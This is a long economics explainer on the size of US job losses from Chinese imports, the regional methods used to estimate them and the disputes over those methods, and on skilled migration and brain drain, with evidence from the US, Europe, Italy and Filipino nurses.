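Public support for tariffs did not depend much on whether they worked. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 failed to bring the factory jobs that Donald Trump had promised, and they raised consumer prices. In a 2019 poll, 37% of Republican voters agreed that the tariffs hurt the United States more than China, yet 80% supported them. In the 2020 election, voters in places whose industries the tariffs protected became more likely to support Trump.

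## How large the losses from trade were

Estimates of how many jobs Americans lost to Chinese competition range from about half a million to about 4 million, partly because they cover different years and kinds of work. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) counted only manufacturing jobs and stopped at 2007. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, continued to 2011 and included other industries. The highest figures in the press come from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that bases its estimates on the trade deficit. Its *China trade deal will not restore 3.7 million U.S. jobs* covers the period up to 2018.

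| Jobs lost | Years | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 982,000 | 2000–2007 | Manufacturing, from comparing commuting zones | Autor and colleagues |
| 1.53 million | 1990–2007 | The same, with the 1990s added | Autor and colleagues |
| 560,000 | 1999–2011 | Manufacturing, direct competition only | Acemoglu and colleagues |
| 985,000 | 1999–2011 | Manufacturing, with lost orders to suppliers | Acemoglu and colleagues |
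| 1.98 million | 1999–2011 | All industries, with lost orders to suppliers | Acemoglu and colleagues |
| 2.37 million | 1999–2011 | All industries, from comparing commuting zones | Acemoglu and colleagues |
| 2.8 million | 2001–2018 | Manufacturing, from the trade deficit | Economic Policy Institute |
| 3.7 million | 2001–2018 | All industries, from the trade deficit | Economic Policy Institute |

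### What each total counts

To get the figure of about 1 million, Autor and his co-authors took an effect they had measured between commuting zones and applied it to the whole country. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, the share of working-age adults in factory jobs fell by 0.596 percentage points. Imports grew by about $1,840 per worker between 2000 and 2007, when the mainland had an average of 186.5 million people of working age:

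$$186.5\text{ million} \times (1.84 \times 0.596\%) \times 0.48 \approx 0.98\text{ million}$$

The 0.48 corrects for the source of import growth. The researchers calculated that 48% of the variation in that growth came from China's own rise and attributed the rest to American demand, which should do less harm to American factories. Without the correction, the total would be about 2 million, so the well-known figure is a conservative estimate.

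Acemoglu and his co-authors began with national industries instead of places and estimated that direct competition eliminated 560,000 factory jobs. But a factory that closes also stops buying from its suppliers. Producers of iron ore and similar ores, for example, sell 83% of their output to manufacturers, mostly steel mills. Including the jobs lost at suppliers raised the estimate to 1.98 million, about half of them outside manufacturing.

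Their separate comparison of commuting zones gave an estimate of 2.37 million jobs lost. Nearly all of these jobs were in industries they call exposed, which include forestry, wholesale trade and repair services as well as manufacturing. AEI's *You Autor Know* (2025), an essay critical of this research, mistakenly treats them all as manufacturing jobs.

The researchers have described the 2 million figure inconsistently. In their paper, they call it a lower bound because it leaves out some national effects, but Autor called it "something of an upper bound" in an interview quoted by the Cato Institute.

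In 2025 Autor and colleagues gave a new range of 1.5 million to 2 million manufacturing jobs lost to trade from 2000 to 2007, which they described as about a quarter of the decline. These figures are inconsistent, because manufacturing employment fell by about 3.2 million in those years and a quarter of that is 800,000. They cite the two earlier papers, so the range may combine the estimates of 1.53 million for 1990 to 2007 and 1.98 million for all industries.

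The Economic Policy Institute estimates how many workers it would take to make the goods that America imports from China, then subtracts the jobs that depend on exports to China. It estimates that between 2001 and 2018 imports displaced 4.4 million jobs and exports supported 0.7 million, for a net loss of 3.7 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The US Trade Deficit With China Has Cost 3.4 Million US Jobs* (2018) reports an earlier version of the estimate, with 4.14 million jobs lost before subtracting those supported by exports and 3.36 million after.

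Much of the gap between 3.7 million and the academic totals comes from the different dates they cover, since the institute's own count for 2011 was 2.6 million. Its method is still the weakest of the three. It assumes that without the imports, Americans would have made the same goods themselves and nothing else would have changed. When imports fell in 2009, the institute's count of displaced jobs fell by about 340,000, which implies that factories were rehiring during a deep recession. But Acemoglu and his co-authors found that the industries China had hit hardest before 2007 kept losing jobs at an unusually high rate until 2011.

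### From regions to a national total

Because the regional method measures only differences between places, it cannot by itself give a national total. Suppose the effect of Chinese imports on jobs in town *i* is

$$\Delta L_i = \alpha + \beta x_i$$

where *x* is the town's trade exposure, β is the effect of each point of exposure and α is an effect that every town shares. The invented towns of Ashby and Barton had exposures of 4.5 and 1.0. If each point costs a town 100 jobs, the national result still depends on α:

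| Effect shared by both towns | Ashby | Barton | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −450 | −100 | 350 | −550 |
| Cheaper parts create 150 jobs in each | −300 | +50 | 350 | −250 |
| Weaker national spending costs each 150 jobs | −600 | −250 | 350 | −850 |

The difference between the towns is 350 jobs in every row, and the researchers can measure only that difference. They cannot isolate α from everything else that happened to the whole country in those years. To get a national total, they in effect set it to zero. Autor and his co-authors acknowledged in 2013 that their total "supposes" an effect on the absolute number of jobs. They thought this reasonable because imports from China had grown so much more than exports to it.

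The problem could be worse for AI, because exposure to it is spread so evenly. If AI eliminated jobs almost everywhere at once, most of the loss would be in α, and a comparison between regions could find very little of it even if the national loss were severe.

Regions also affect each other. If a furniture factory in Ashby closes, a sawmill in another state may lose its orders, but a furniture factory in Barton may win some of Ashby's customers. People who lose work in Ashby also buy fewer cars from Michigan. A simple comparison of zones leaves out these effects or attributes them to the wrong place.

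Ugolini and Verma (2025), in *An Econometric Framework for General Equilibrium Analysis of Trade Shocks*, tried to include two of them, supplier links and competition between places. They estimated the cost of shipping goods between 722 zones by road, rail, water and air. They combined these costs with data on which industries buy from which to trace the effects of Chinese imports from zone to zone. In the ordinary comparison, which leaves out links between zones, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to these imports lowered the share of adults in factory jobs by 0.33 percentage points. Including the links cut the estimated fall by about 60%, to 0.13 points.

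In Ugolini and Verma's model, supplier links made the losses worse, as Acemoglu and his co-authors had found. But weaker domestic competition reduced the losses by more than supplier links increased them, because factories elsewhere picked up customers whom Chinese producers had not fully supplied. Adding services to the model raised the loss to 0.16 points.

If the same 60% applied to the total of 982,000, about 390,000 jobs would remain. This is only a rough illustration, because the result depends on a model in which wages adjust until everyone who wants work at the going rate has it, which leaves little room for the long spells without work that followed many factory closures. Barton's success in winning some of Ashby's customers would also do little to help people in Ashby.

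### Smaller estimates and the replies

Other economists accept the comparison between regions but dispute the size of the losses it shows. Jonathan Rothwell of Gallup alleged "serious flaws" in the 2013 study, according to *Economists argue about the impact of Chinese imports on America* (2017). He worried that something other than China might have hurt factory regions in the 2000s, so he let the effect of a zone's manufacturing share differ between the 1990s and the 2000s. With that change, 12 of 22 results lost statistical significance. The Money Illusion's *Rothwell on Autor, Dorn and Hanson* quotes his conclusion that workers in the most exposed industries run about the same risk of layoff as workers whose competitors are mostly American.

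Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2017), in *Comment on Jonathan Rothwell's Critique of Autor, Dorn, and Hanson (2013)*, replied that Rothwell should also have let the effect of imports differ between the decades. When they made both changes, 15 of the 19 originally significant results remained significant. The loss of manufacturing jobs held up even in Rothwell's own test. Three of the four results that lost significance concerned weekly pay, which the researchers agreed their data measured badly. If low-paid workers lose their jobs, for instance, the average pay of those still working goes up. The finding that average pay fell in exposed places is therefore shaky. The earnings losses in *Trade Adjustment* are much more reliable, because that study followed the same people from year to year.

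A second dispute concerned the housing boom. Feenstra, Ma and Xu argued that factory regions had gained less from the boom and that the 2013 study had wrongly counted the missing construction jobs as losses from trade with China. According to a summary by AIER, a free-market research institute, correcting for this would cut the losses by about half, to around 800,000. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2017) replied in *Response to Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma, and Yuan Xu's Comment* that causation probably ran the other way, since people who lose factory jobs don't buy bigger houses. When they used only the changes in house prices that trade was unlikely to have caused, their main results barely changed. This is a good reply, because if imports had depressed the housing market, adjusting for housing would hide part of the damage.

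Trade statistics count the full price of a phone that arrives from China as a Chinese import, even if it contains American chips and American design. Jakubik and Stolzenburg subtracted the American part of the value and credited the rest to the industries that had produced it. AEI compared their estimates with the 2013 ones, using two zones with 200,000 working-age people each, one a standard deviation more exposed than the other. The more exposed zone would have 1,677 fewer factory jobs in 2007 by the 2013 estimates and 762 fewer by Jakubik and Stolzenburg's.

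AEI lists several more studies with similar results. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel made two changes to the method and found an effect 55% smaller than the original. De Chaisemartin and Lei got imprecise results, two out of three of them positive. AEI presumes that the corrections combined would shrink the effect more than any one alone, but some of them could be removing the same error, in which case their reductions would not add up.

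AEI also asks what would have happened if China had stayed closed. Vietnam or Mexico might have sold America the same goods, or factories might have automated sooner. This is a fair objection to blaming China for the whole loss. It matters less for understanding what happens to a town when its main industry goes, because furniture workers in Hickory would lose their jobs whichever country the imports came from.

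### Plants that stopped being factories

The most important challenge is that much of the manufacturing job loss attributed to Chinese imports came from plants that stayed open but changed their main activity. In *The China Shock Revisited*, Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) used confidential Census Bureau records of nearly every private workplace in the country and found that Chinese imports explained about 25% of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1997 and 2007. Plants that changed their main activity accounted for about 40% of that effect. A typical one would have stopped making electrical goods and begun to design, market and distribute them.

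When such a plant changes category, all its jobs disappear from the manufacturing figures, even though some of its staff may still work there, so the statistics overstate how many people lost a job. But Bloom and his co-authors warn against treating the change as mere relabelling, because these plants shrank on average and the records do not show whether the people who design the goods used to make them.

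Bloom and his co-authors also found that growth in services made up for the factory losses in the average exposed zone. Acemoglu and his co-authors had found almost no such growth, but their estimate was so imprecise that it was also consistent with gains in local services equal to about two thirds of the lost jobs. Bloom and his co-authors trace most of the disagreement to technical choices, such as how to classify industries and which years to compare, and say that none of these is necessarily right or wrong. The years they used, 1997 and 2007, have one clear advantage because in both the Census Bureau asked every workplace what it did.

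The average conceals a large difference between places. Bloom and his co-authors separated zones with many graduates from zones with few graduates and a lot of manufacturing:

| Effect of Chinese imports, % of local jobs per year, 1997–2007 | Manufacturing | Services | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many graduates | −0.21 | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| Few graduates, much manufacturing | −0.21 | +0.29 | +0.08 |

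Plants switched to services almost only in the educated zones. In the other zones, which include much of the Midwest and the South, firms shut down or cut staff at the plants they kept open. So the correction to the national figures hardly applies to places like Hickory. This difference between zones also supports EIG's view of educated places, though AI can now do a good deal of the design, management and sales work that plants there switched to.

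In reply, Autor and colleagues accept that firms created service jobs but point out that displaced factory workers mostly did not get them. They slightly misdescribe the 40% as jobs that firms moved from one location to another, when it refers to plants that changed what they did on the same site. Their main point still holds, and both groups of researchers agree that the new jobs and the displaced workers were often in different places.

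### Offshoring by American firms

The regional studies cannot separate offshoring from import competition, so their totals include losses from much of the offshoring to China but don't show how large those losses were. Direct evidence has to come from the firms themselves, and research on American multinationals by Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar suggests that the offshoring was substantial.

Census Bureau records support the same conclusion. About 80% of the factory jobs lost to Chinese imports were in firms that were also adding service jobs, as one would expect if companies were sending production abroad and keeping the design work. Bloom, Handley and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft, *The Impact of Chinese Trade on U.S. Employment* (2019), that offshoring appeared to drive the losses. But the records cover only the United States, so they cannot show whether a firm that closed a plant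 in Ohio opened a plant in China or hired one there.

Offshoring can also protect some jobs at home. Magyari compared firms instead of regions and found that between 1997 and 2007, firms more exposed to Chinese imports did better at keeping or adding manufacturing jobs. Cheaper imports lowered their costs, and they moved staff to plants in industries that faced less competition. This is consistent with the regional studies, because a firm can add jobs overall while closing a plant in one town. But Magyari's result makes it less certain that the national loss was as large as the regional figures imply.

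Autor and his co-authors also found that factory employment did not fall more in zones where many people had jobs that they could, in principle, do from anywhere. The test measures which jobs firms could move, not which ones they did, so it is better evidence against a wave of remote office work leaving these places than against factories closing.

### Germany, Japan and cheaper parts

Several other rich countries also bought a lot from China but lost fewer jobs. Reviewing this research, Autor and colleagues report large losses in the United States and Britain, where imports rose sharply and exports did not. Germany and Switzerland lost less because they sold much more to China. In Japan, areas that specialised in the industries where Chinese imports grew fastest gained jobs.

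Japan gained partly because many of its imports were cheap parts for its own factories. Kiyota and colleagues estimate that in Japan and South Korea, jobs gained from imported parts offset most of the jobs lost to imports of finished Chinese goods. They also found sizeable job gains from imported parts in Germany, but not in the United States, Britain or France.

That is a problem for Slok, who expects the United States to have had the same benefit. An estimate by Wang and colleagues, which AEI cites, supports him. They estimate that cheaper inputs raised total employment even in exposed American zones, with most of the gain outside manufacturing. The two results may be compatible if cheap Chinese computers helped American offices and hospitals more than cheap Chinese parts helped American factories.

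Feenstra, Ma and Xu estimate that growth in American exports may have offset most of the jobs lost to imports, though their estimates are imprecise. Exports to China alone could hardly have done this, because they grew only about a quarter as much as imports from China.

### What consumers gained

Chinese imports gave Americans more products to choose from, and several studies have found that they also lowered consumer prices. Econlib (2016) cites an estimate by Handley and Limão that consumers' gain from the surge in these imports was of the same order of magnitude as their gain from all new imports in the preceding decade.

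Small gains to many people can add up to more than large losses to a few. Suppose lower prices were worth $100 a year to each of 300 million Americans. The total would be $30 billion a year, or $30,000 for each of a million lost jobs. But a laid-off furniture worker would get the same $100 as everyone else, so the country could gain overall while a minority of its people ended up poorer.

Economists who use models of the whole economy to add up gains and losses often find that the country gained from trade. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro found that the China shock reduced manufacturing employment but raised employment overall. Such results depend on how easily workers in the model can change jobs or move. Autor and his co-authors studied records of real workers and found less movement and more lasting joblessness than is assumed in the optimistic models.

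Ugolini and Verma's model has the opposite problem, because in it Chinese competition makes so many American producers cut back that the overall price level rises, even though Chinese goods are cheaper. This is hard to reconcile with the studies of actual prices, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on Ugolini and Verma's 60% figure.

### Where the estimates agree

These critics still find that places more exposed to Chinese imports lost more factory jobs than other places did, with the partial exception of de Chaisemartin and Lei, whose results were too imprecise to settle the question. The disagreement is mostly about how many jobs were lost. The losses of individual workers are also well established, and measuring them doesn't require a national total.

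AEI also disputes the whole idea of a shock. The share of working-age Americans in manufacturing fell by 1.9% a year from 1969 to 1999 and by 2.0% a year from 1999 to 2019, with no obvious break. But the second average combines a steep fall with a slight recovery. After being about the same in 2000 as in 1991, the number of factory jobs fell by a third by 2011 and then rose slightly. A town can adjust to a slow decline as people retire, but it has much less chance to adjust when a third of the factory jobs disappear in eleven years.

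The national total is much less certain. The evidence is consistent with a loss of about half a million to 2 million manufacturing jobs by 2011. Whether total employment also fell depends on effects shared by all regions, which regional comparisons cannot measure, and on how many service jobs the imports created. There is less disagreement about factory regions with few graduates, where even Bloom and his co-authors found that new service jobs barely replaced the lost factory jobs.

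## Whether skilled people leave declining regions, and what their leaving does

Factory regions with few graduates recovered worst from Chinese imports. A common explanation is that their educated young people had left, which Adam Ozimek of EIG gives as one reason many factory towns are weak. But graduates may instead have left because the jobs had gone, and some places never had many graduates.

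Researchers can separate these possibilities if they find an event that changes only the jobs or only the people. Chinese imports eliminated jobs for reasons that had little to do with who lived nearby, so researchers can use them to test whether job losses make graduates leave. To test whether departures reduce the number of jobs, economists have studied Italians who emigrated because other countries' economies were doing well.

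### Who moved after the factories closed

In the early 1990s Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz found that when an American region lost jobs, migration brought its employment rate back to normal within about a decade. *Convergence and Divergence*, a preliminary draft by Turner, reports that John Bound and Harry Holzer later found that graduates adjusted faster to a fall in local demand, while less educated people were more likely to stop working.

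A plant closure need not cause a brain drain from a factory town, even if graduates are more likely to move after losing a job, because it may put a smaller share of them out of work. Suppose a closure puts 8% of a town's non-graduates and 2% of its graduates out of work. If one in ten of those non-graduates and three in ten of those graduates move away, the town loses 0.8% of its non-graduates and 0.6% of its graduates.

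If AI mainly replaces office work, the people who lose their jobs will be those who move most readily. San Jose could then lose a larger share of its graduates than the factory towns did, provided other cities are still hiring them.

Greenland, Lopresti and McHenry found that in the decade after the China shock, population growth slowed in the places exposed to it, especially among young people and the less educated. Most of the effect took seven to ten years to appear.

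In *Trading Places*, Autor and colleagues also divided people by where they were born. The table compares a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th, using their estimates for 2000 to 2018:

| Working-age group | Effect of higher exposure on its size, per decade |
|---|---|
| Born in the US, high school or less | −0.1% |
| Born in the US, some college or more | −0.5% |
| Born abroad, high school or less | −3.0% |
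| Born abroad, some college or more | −4.0% |

The effects for people born in the United States are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect for all immigrants together is significant, but the separate effects for the two immigrant groups are just short of significance. People who had been to college seem to have responded more, as Bound and Holzer would have predicted, but the difference is too uncertain to rely on. The "some college" category combines graduates with people who never finished a degree, so it could hide some movement of graduates.

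### Why so few people left

Americans tend to settle close to where they grew up. Immigrants moved most readily, but they mostly lived outside the factory regions. They made up 8.5% of working-age people in the more exposed zone and 14.1% in the less exposed one. Most of the large wave of Latin American immigration came after the factories had moved to small towns, and the new arrivals settled where earlier immigrants had, along the Mexican border, in South Florida and in a few large cities.

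The more exposed zone would have had to lose about 0.6% more of its working-age people, without losing any more jobs, for its employment rate to keep up with the less exposed zone's. Departing immigrants made up less than a fifth of that. Immigrants did more to even out local job losses in the 2008 recession, probably because many had recently moved to the cities where house-building then collapsed.

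People also stayed because they lacked good alternatives. Autor and colleagues found that fewer people left a zone when Chinese imports had also hit places with a similar mix of immigrants, where its residents might otherwise have moved. This somewhat supports the idea that furniture workers stayed because other furniture towns were in the same trouble.

Housing costs may also affect whether people leave. Albert and Monras (2020), in *Why Immigration is Different from Import Competition*, try to explain why employment recovers in places that receive many immigrants but not in places exposed to imports. Immigrants mostly settle in cities with expensive housing, where people are more willing to move away when local conditions worsen. Import competition also hits places with cheap housing, where people are less willing to leave.

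### Graduates gathered where there were already many

A small average effect could hide a brain drain from some cities if others gained graduates. Quintana González (2019), in *Import Competition, Regional Divergence, and the Rise of the Skilled City*, looked for this in 321 urban commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. He let the effect of imports vary with how educated a city already was. In simplified form, his model is

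$$\Delta G_i = \beta\,\Delta IP_i + \gamma\,(\Delta IP_i \times h_i) + \text{controls}$$

Here Δ*G* is growth in the number of graduates of working age, Δ*IP* is trade exposure and *h* is the initial share of graduates among workers outside manufacturing. If γ is positive, the same imports do more to attract graduates, or less to drive them away, in a city that already has many. He found a large difference:

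| Effect of high rather than low exposure, per decade | Number of graduates | Graduates' real pay |
|---|---|---|
| Educated city (75th percentile) | +12.6% | +3.3% |
| Less educated city (25th percentile) | −5.6% | −2.9% |

San Jose, Raleigh and Austin had large exposed factories and many graduates. Reading and Harrisburg in Pennsylvania and Dayton in Ohio had similar factories but few graduates. In Quintana González's account, local service firms could hire the workers that shrinking factories let go. Where those firms did skilled work, they grew, became more productive and attracted graduates from elsewhere.

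In Dayton, the number of graduates and their pay fell together, which suggests that employers wanted fewer of them. If graduates had left for reasons of their own, employers should have had to pay more for the scarcer graduates who remained. In these cities, the loss of graduates looks more like a result of decline than its original cause, though it could have made the decline worse.

The 5.6% fall is also relative to less exposed cities, so it doesn't mean that 5.6% of graduates left. Quintana González found that arrivals in thriving regions mattered more than departures from declining ones, so a town can fall behind because graduates from elsewhere don't move there.

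He adjusted for local industry, population and export potential, but educated cities may have other advantages that explain part of the gap. He also found no effect on the number of people without degrees. That conflicts with what Greenland and colleagues found, but his data stop in 2007, before much of the slower response had appeared.

### More education, but perhaps somewhere else

Young people in a factory town can also respond by staying in education. Turner found that a gap of ten percentage points in high-school completion between two commuting zones typically narrowed by about 6.8 points between 1990 and 2014. A similar gap in college enrolment narrowed by only 1.5 points between 1990 and 2007. Gaps in bachelor's degrees widened between states and hardly changed between commuting zones.

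Import competition had similar effects. In exposed areas, more young people stayed in high school and enrolled in college, particularly women, but the number of degrees rose little. Turner suspects that cuts in public funding for schools and colleges were partly to blame. Some graduates may also have moved away, but her data do not track students from home to college to a first job.

*Do Human Capital Adjustments Protect Youths from Structural Change?* (Smith, 2024) follows individual students, but only in Texas. It compares counties with above-median and below-median exposure to China's new trade status in 2000, and students who started high school before and after the change. It assigns each student to the county where they lived before the change, so students who later left an exposed county still count as exposed.

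Exposed students were 4% more likely to enrol in a public college in Texas and 8% more likely to earn a bachelor's degree by age 25. They took 22% fewer industrial courses in high school, and enrolment in manufacturing programmes at two-year colleges fell by 37%.

Young workers who had already left education when the shock came lost an average of $1,248 a year over the next decade. Students young enough to change their plans earned $1,158 a year more at ages 26 to 30 than they would have if the shock had hurt them as much as it hurt those workers. Smith concludes that the students avoided more than 90% of the loss.

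The extra degrees can explain only a little of the higher earnings. The 8% increase is 1.1 percentage points, or about one extra degree for every 90 students. Even if each extra degree was worth $30,000 a year, the average student's earnings would rise by only about $330. Students from poor families did not go to college in greater numbers, yet at 30 they earned $1,643 more. Choosing other subjects probably helped, and it may also have helped that these students had not yet started a career in a factory.

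The result also depends on a forecast of what would have happened without the shock. Incomes in the exposed Texan counties had been growing faster than elsewhere in the 1990s, and Smith assumes that differences between the two groups of counties would have followed their earlier trends. The main findings held when Smith relaxed that assumption.

The earnings records do not include where people lived or worked, so it is unknown whether these students stayed in their home counties. Exposed students were no more likely than others to disappear from the Texas records, so there is no sign of a large exodus from the state. They were more likely to attend college outside their home county, usually in another exposed county, but college location is a poor guide to where someone lives at 30.

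Smith's and Turner's findings can therefore both be right, because an exposed town might raise more graduates than before and still have no more of them living there. Texas may also be a favourable case, since it shares property-tax money between school districts, which protected school budgets in the exposed counties.

### Europe's talent development trap

European officials worry about a wider group of regions, many of which were never factory regions. The European Commission's *Harnessing talent in Europe’s regions* (2023) describes places with shrinking workforces and too few graduates as being in a "talent development trap". A region is in the trap if it meets three conditions:

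- Its population aged 25 to 64 shrank by more than 7.5 per 1,000 residents a year between 2015 and 2020.
- In 2020 a smaller share of that age group had a degree or similar qualification than in the EU as a whole.
- That share had grown by less than 2.2 percentage points, half the increase in the EU.

The Commission counted 46 such regions, with 74 million people. They include Sicily, Lorraine in France, Saxony-Anhalt in Germany and nearly all of Bulgaria. It classed another 36, with 59 million people, as at risk because they lost more than 2 per 1,000 of their residents aged 15 to 39 each year through net migration. These include Extremadura in Spain and Nord-Pas de Calais, an old coal and textile region in France.

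None of the three conditions for the trap mentions migration. A region can meet them because many people retire, few young people replace them and those few don't go to university. The European Commission also published a breakdown of the change in population aged 25 to 64:

| Yearly change per 1,000 residents, 2015–2019 | In the trap | At risk | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural change | −7.7 | −4.4 | −2.1 |
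| Net migration | −2.6 | −1.4 | +3.2 |
| Total | −10.3 | −5.8 | +1.1 |

Natural change, here the number of people who turn 25 minus those who turn 65 or die, accounts for three quarters of the decline in the trapped regions. But migration explains about half of the difference of 11.4 per 1,000 between them and other regions, which gained people from elsewhere. Young people who left in earlier decades had their children elsewhere, so some of today's natural decline may be a delayed effect of migration.

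The Commission expected slightly more people to move into the trapped regions than out of them from 2025 to 2029, but still expected their working-age population to fall by 9.3 per 1,000 a year. Persuading young people to stay can therefore slow the decline but is unlikely to stop it. The Commission nonetheless plans to present a "right to stay" strategy by early 2027 to help young people remain where they were born, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* (2026).

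Being in the trap also doesn't reliably indicate that a region has lost factories. Between 2010 and 2018, industry's share of employment in these 46 regions rose by 0.3 percentage points, while farming's share fell by 2.9 points. In the EU, industry's share fell by 0.4 points. Lorraine may resemble Youngstown, but many of the others are rural areas where people are leaving farming.

Journalists often treat the whole list as a map of brain drain. Gomez's *How can the European Union tackle 'brain drain'?* adds the two groups together and describes all 82 regions as affected. The European Data Journalism Network's *Brain drain* (February 2026) keeps the groups apart but presents the Commission's counts as current, although they are based on changes between 2015 and 2020.

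EDJNet reports that graduates in Spain mostly move from inland regions to Madrid and the coast, and that those living elsewhere in the EU equal only 1.5% of the graduates in Spain. The figure is above 10% for Romania and Croatia, and most Lithuanian graduates who leave their regions go abroad. When a graduate moves from Extremadura to Madrid, Spain can still tax them and spend some of the money in Extremadura, which it can't do if they move to Germany.

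Miguel González Leonardo, a demographer whom EDJNet interviewed, says Spain trains more graduates than its economy can absorb. If so, keeping them at home would leave more of them in jobs that don't need a degree. His claim fits the evidence from Dayton, where employers seem to have wanted fewer graduates.

### Emigration and new firms in Italy

Graduates might also create jobs by starting firms, so a region could lose more than their labour when they leave. Anelli, Basso and colleagues (2022), in *Emigration and Entrepreneurial Drain*, tested this in Italy for the period after the financial crisis, when emigration tripled between 2010 and 2015. Graduates and people aged 25 to 44 were especially likely to leave.

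A simple comparison would be misleading, because people leave places where business is already bad. The researchers therefore used the fact that Italians often move to places where people from their own town have settled. For each of 686 local labour markets, they predicted emigration from

$$Z_i = \sum_d \frac{N_{id}}{P_i}\,g_d$$

where *N* is the number of people from area *i* already living in country *d* in 2000, *P* is the area's population and *g* is how well country *d*'s economy did from 2008 to 2015. Two Italian towns might have equally weak economies, but if one has many former residents in Germany, more of its young people will go there when Germany is hiring. In practice, most of the useful variation came from links with Germany and Switzerland.

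The method fails if towns with such links were already developing differently from other towns. The researchers found no relation between the links and economic trends before 2008, which makes this less likely.

An increase of one standard deviation in emigration, about 1.7% of the working-age population, led to 194 fewer new firms in the average area, a fall of 4.8%. Existing firms closed at the same rate as before. The researchers divided the loss as follows:

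| Reason for fewer new firms | Share of the loss | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| There were fewer people to start them | 36% | 70 |
| Emigrants were younger and more educated than average | 17% | 33 |
| People who stayed also started fewer firms | 36–47% | 70–91 |
| Emigrants were more enterprising in other ways | 0–11% | 0–21 |

The third row is the least certain because the researchers calculated it from other studies' estimates of how educated people affect those around them. The second row comes closest to a pure brain drain, and it is fairly small. More than a third of the loss would have occurred even if the emigrants had been average.

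Neither the local employment rate nor wages rose noticeably, even though emigration left fewer people competing for jobs. Anelli and colleagues think the missing firms reduced the demand for labour by about as much as emigration reduced the supply. This weakens the inference from graduates' falling pay in Dayton, because departures can themselves reduce employers' demand for workers.

The researchers warn against applying their result widely, because Italy was in a deep recession and the people who left were unusually skilled. Earlier studies of emigration from Poland and Mexico, where emigrants were typically less educated, found small pay rises for some of those who stayed.

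### Does the decline feed itself?

The European Commission and EDJNet both describe a downward spiral in which graduates leave, the region therefore has fewer new firms and collects less tax, public services get worse, and more people leave. Economists have measured some of these steps, mostly in different countries and after different shocks.

The Italian study measures how much emigration reduces the number of firms, but it covers all emigrants, not just graduates, and does not measure the effect on tax revenue. The European Commission says that revenue falls as population and economic activity decline, while an ageing population needs more spending, but it does not estimate how much departures contribute.

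The American evidence on taxes measures the effects of losing jobs rather than graduates. In the exposed Texas counties, school districts' revenue from local property taxes fell by about $2,800 per pupil, but Smith found that school spending did not fall, because the state made up the difference. In the rest of the country, schools cut spending by 84 cents for every dollar of property tax they lost. A government can therefore keep lost tax revenue from reducing school spending if it shares money between rich and poor places.

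None of these studies measures the last step, from worse services to further departures. Without it, nobody can tell how strong the whole loop is. Suppose *m* people leave at first, and each departure eventually causes *r* more. If *r* is less than one, the total is

$$m + rm + r^2m + \dots = \frac{m}{1-r}$$

Suppose each departure leads to an average of *r* more. If *r* is 0.3, 1,000 initial departures grow to about 1,430 in all, and the decline then stops. It continues without a new shock only if *r* is one or more. No one has estimated *r*, but the average exposed American zone had regained jobs and population by 2019, which would be hard to explain if *r* had been that high.

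## What skilled-migration policy did to the regions that sent workers and those that received them

A nurse who wants to move from Manila to Houston needs a visa, unlike a graduate moving from Dayton to Austin. Governments can therefore abruptly change how many skilled people leave a country, and economists have used such changes to measure the effects of emigration. In *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a review of this research for *Science*, Batista, Han and colleagues (2025) conclude that the chance to emigrate often increases the number of skilled people in the migrants' home country.

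### How a visa can add skills at home

When a nurse emigrates, hospitals in her own country lose her skills. But new visas also lead some young people to train as nurses in the hope of going abroad, and many of them end up staying because there are fewer visas than applicants. Migrants also send money home, and their families may spend part of it on education. Some migrants later return with experience and contacts they couldn't have gained at home.

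The change in the number of skilled people in the country is then

$$\Delta H = T + S + R - M$$

*T* is the number of people who train because they might get a visa, *S* is the number who can train only because of migrants' money, *R* is the number who return and *M* is the number who leave. There is a brain drain if *M* is larger than *T* + *S* + *R*, and a brain gain if it is smaller.

Suppose a country trains 1,000 nurses a year, and 100 of them leave on new visas. If the nursing colleges can't add places, 900 remain. If the hope of a visa attracts 300 extra students and the colleges have room for all of them, 1,200 remain.

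### Filipino nurses

In 2000 the United States released 130,137 unused work visas, and in 2005 it added another 50,000 for nursing and other occupations short of American workers. Nurses in the United States earned about 13 times as much as graduates in the Philippines. The number of Filipino nurses leaving for the United States rose from 1,207 in 1999 to 7,323 in 2006. Jaime Galvez-Tan, a former Philippine health secretary, predicted that the country "will be bled dry of nurses".

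From 2000 to 2006, 26,835 nurses left the Philippines for the United States, while 113,775 people obtained nursing licences in the Philippines, or about four for each nurse who left. McKenzie (2025), a co-author of the *Science* review, describes both figures as additional nurses, but they are totals that include people who would have emigrated or qualified anyway. The ratio therefore does not measure the effect of the US visas.

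Abarcar and Theoharides (2021), in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*, estimated the effect of the visas by comparing provinces. Filipino nurses often follow earlier migrants from the same province, so the new visas mattered most in provinces that already sent many nurses to America. They split 74 provinces in half by nurse migration in 1990, then compared how nurse numbers changed in each half after 2000, adjusting for differences such as how many nurses already worked in each province.

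| | Whole country, total for 2000–2006 | Average high-migration province, extra per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses who left for the US | 26,835 | 32 |
| Newly licensed nurses | 113,775 | 293.6 |
| New licences per departure | 4.2 | 9.2 |

The right-hand column shows only the increase relative to provinces that had sent few nurses. The widely quoted estimate that nine new nurses qualified for each one who left comes from this column.

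Timing probably explains much of the gap between four and nine. A nursing degree takes four years, so students who enrolled in 2003 could not take the licensing exam until about 2007. The total for 2000 to 2006 therefore leaves out most of the students whom the visas attracted, while the estimate of nine includes licences from later years. Nationwide, the number of nursing graduates rose from about 11,300 in 2002 to about 113,500 in 2009.

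Like the studies of Chinese imports, this one measures only differences between places, so multiplying the number of emigrants by nine would not give a reliable national total.

The extra nursing candidates were also less well prepared. About 38% of them passed the licensing exam, compared with 58% of candidates before the visas. Most of the extra students had switched from other subjects and would have gone to college anyway. The country still gained graduates, because more students finished their degrees. The average high-migration province had about 560 more graduates a year across all subjects, compared with the 32 extra nurses who left.

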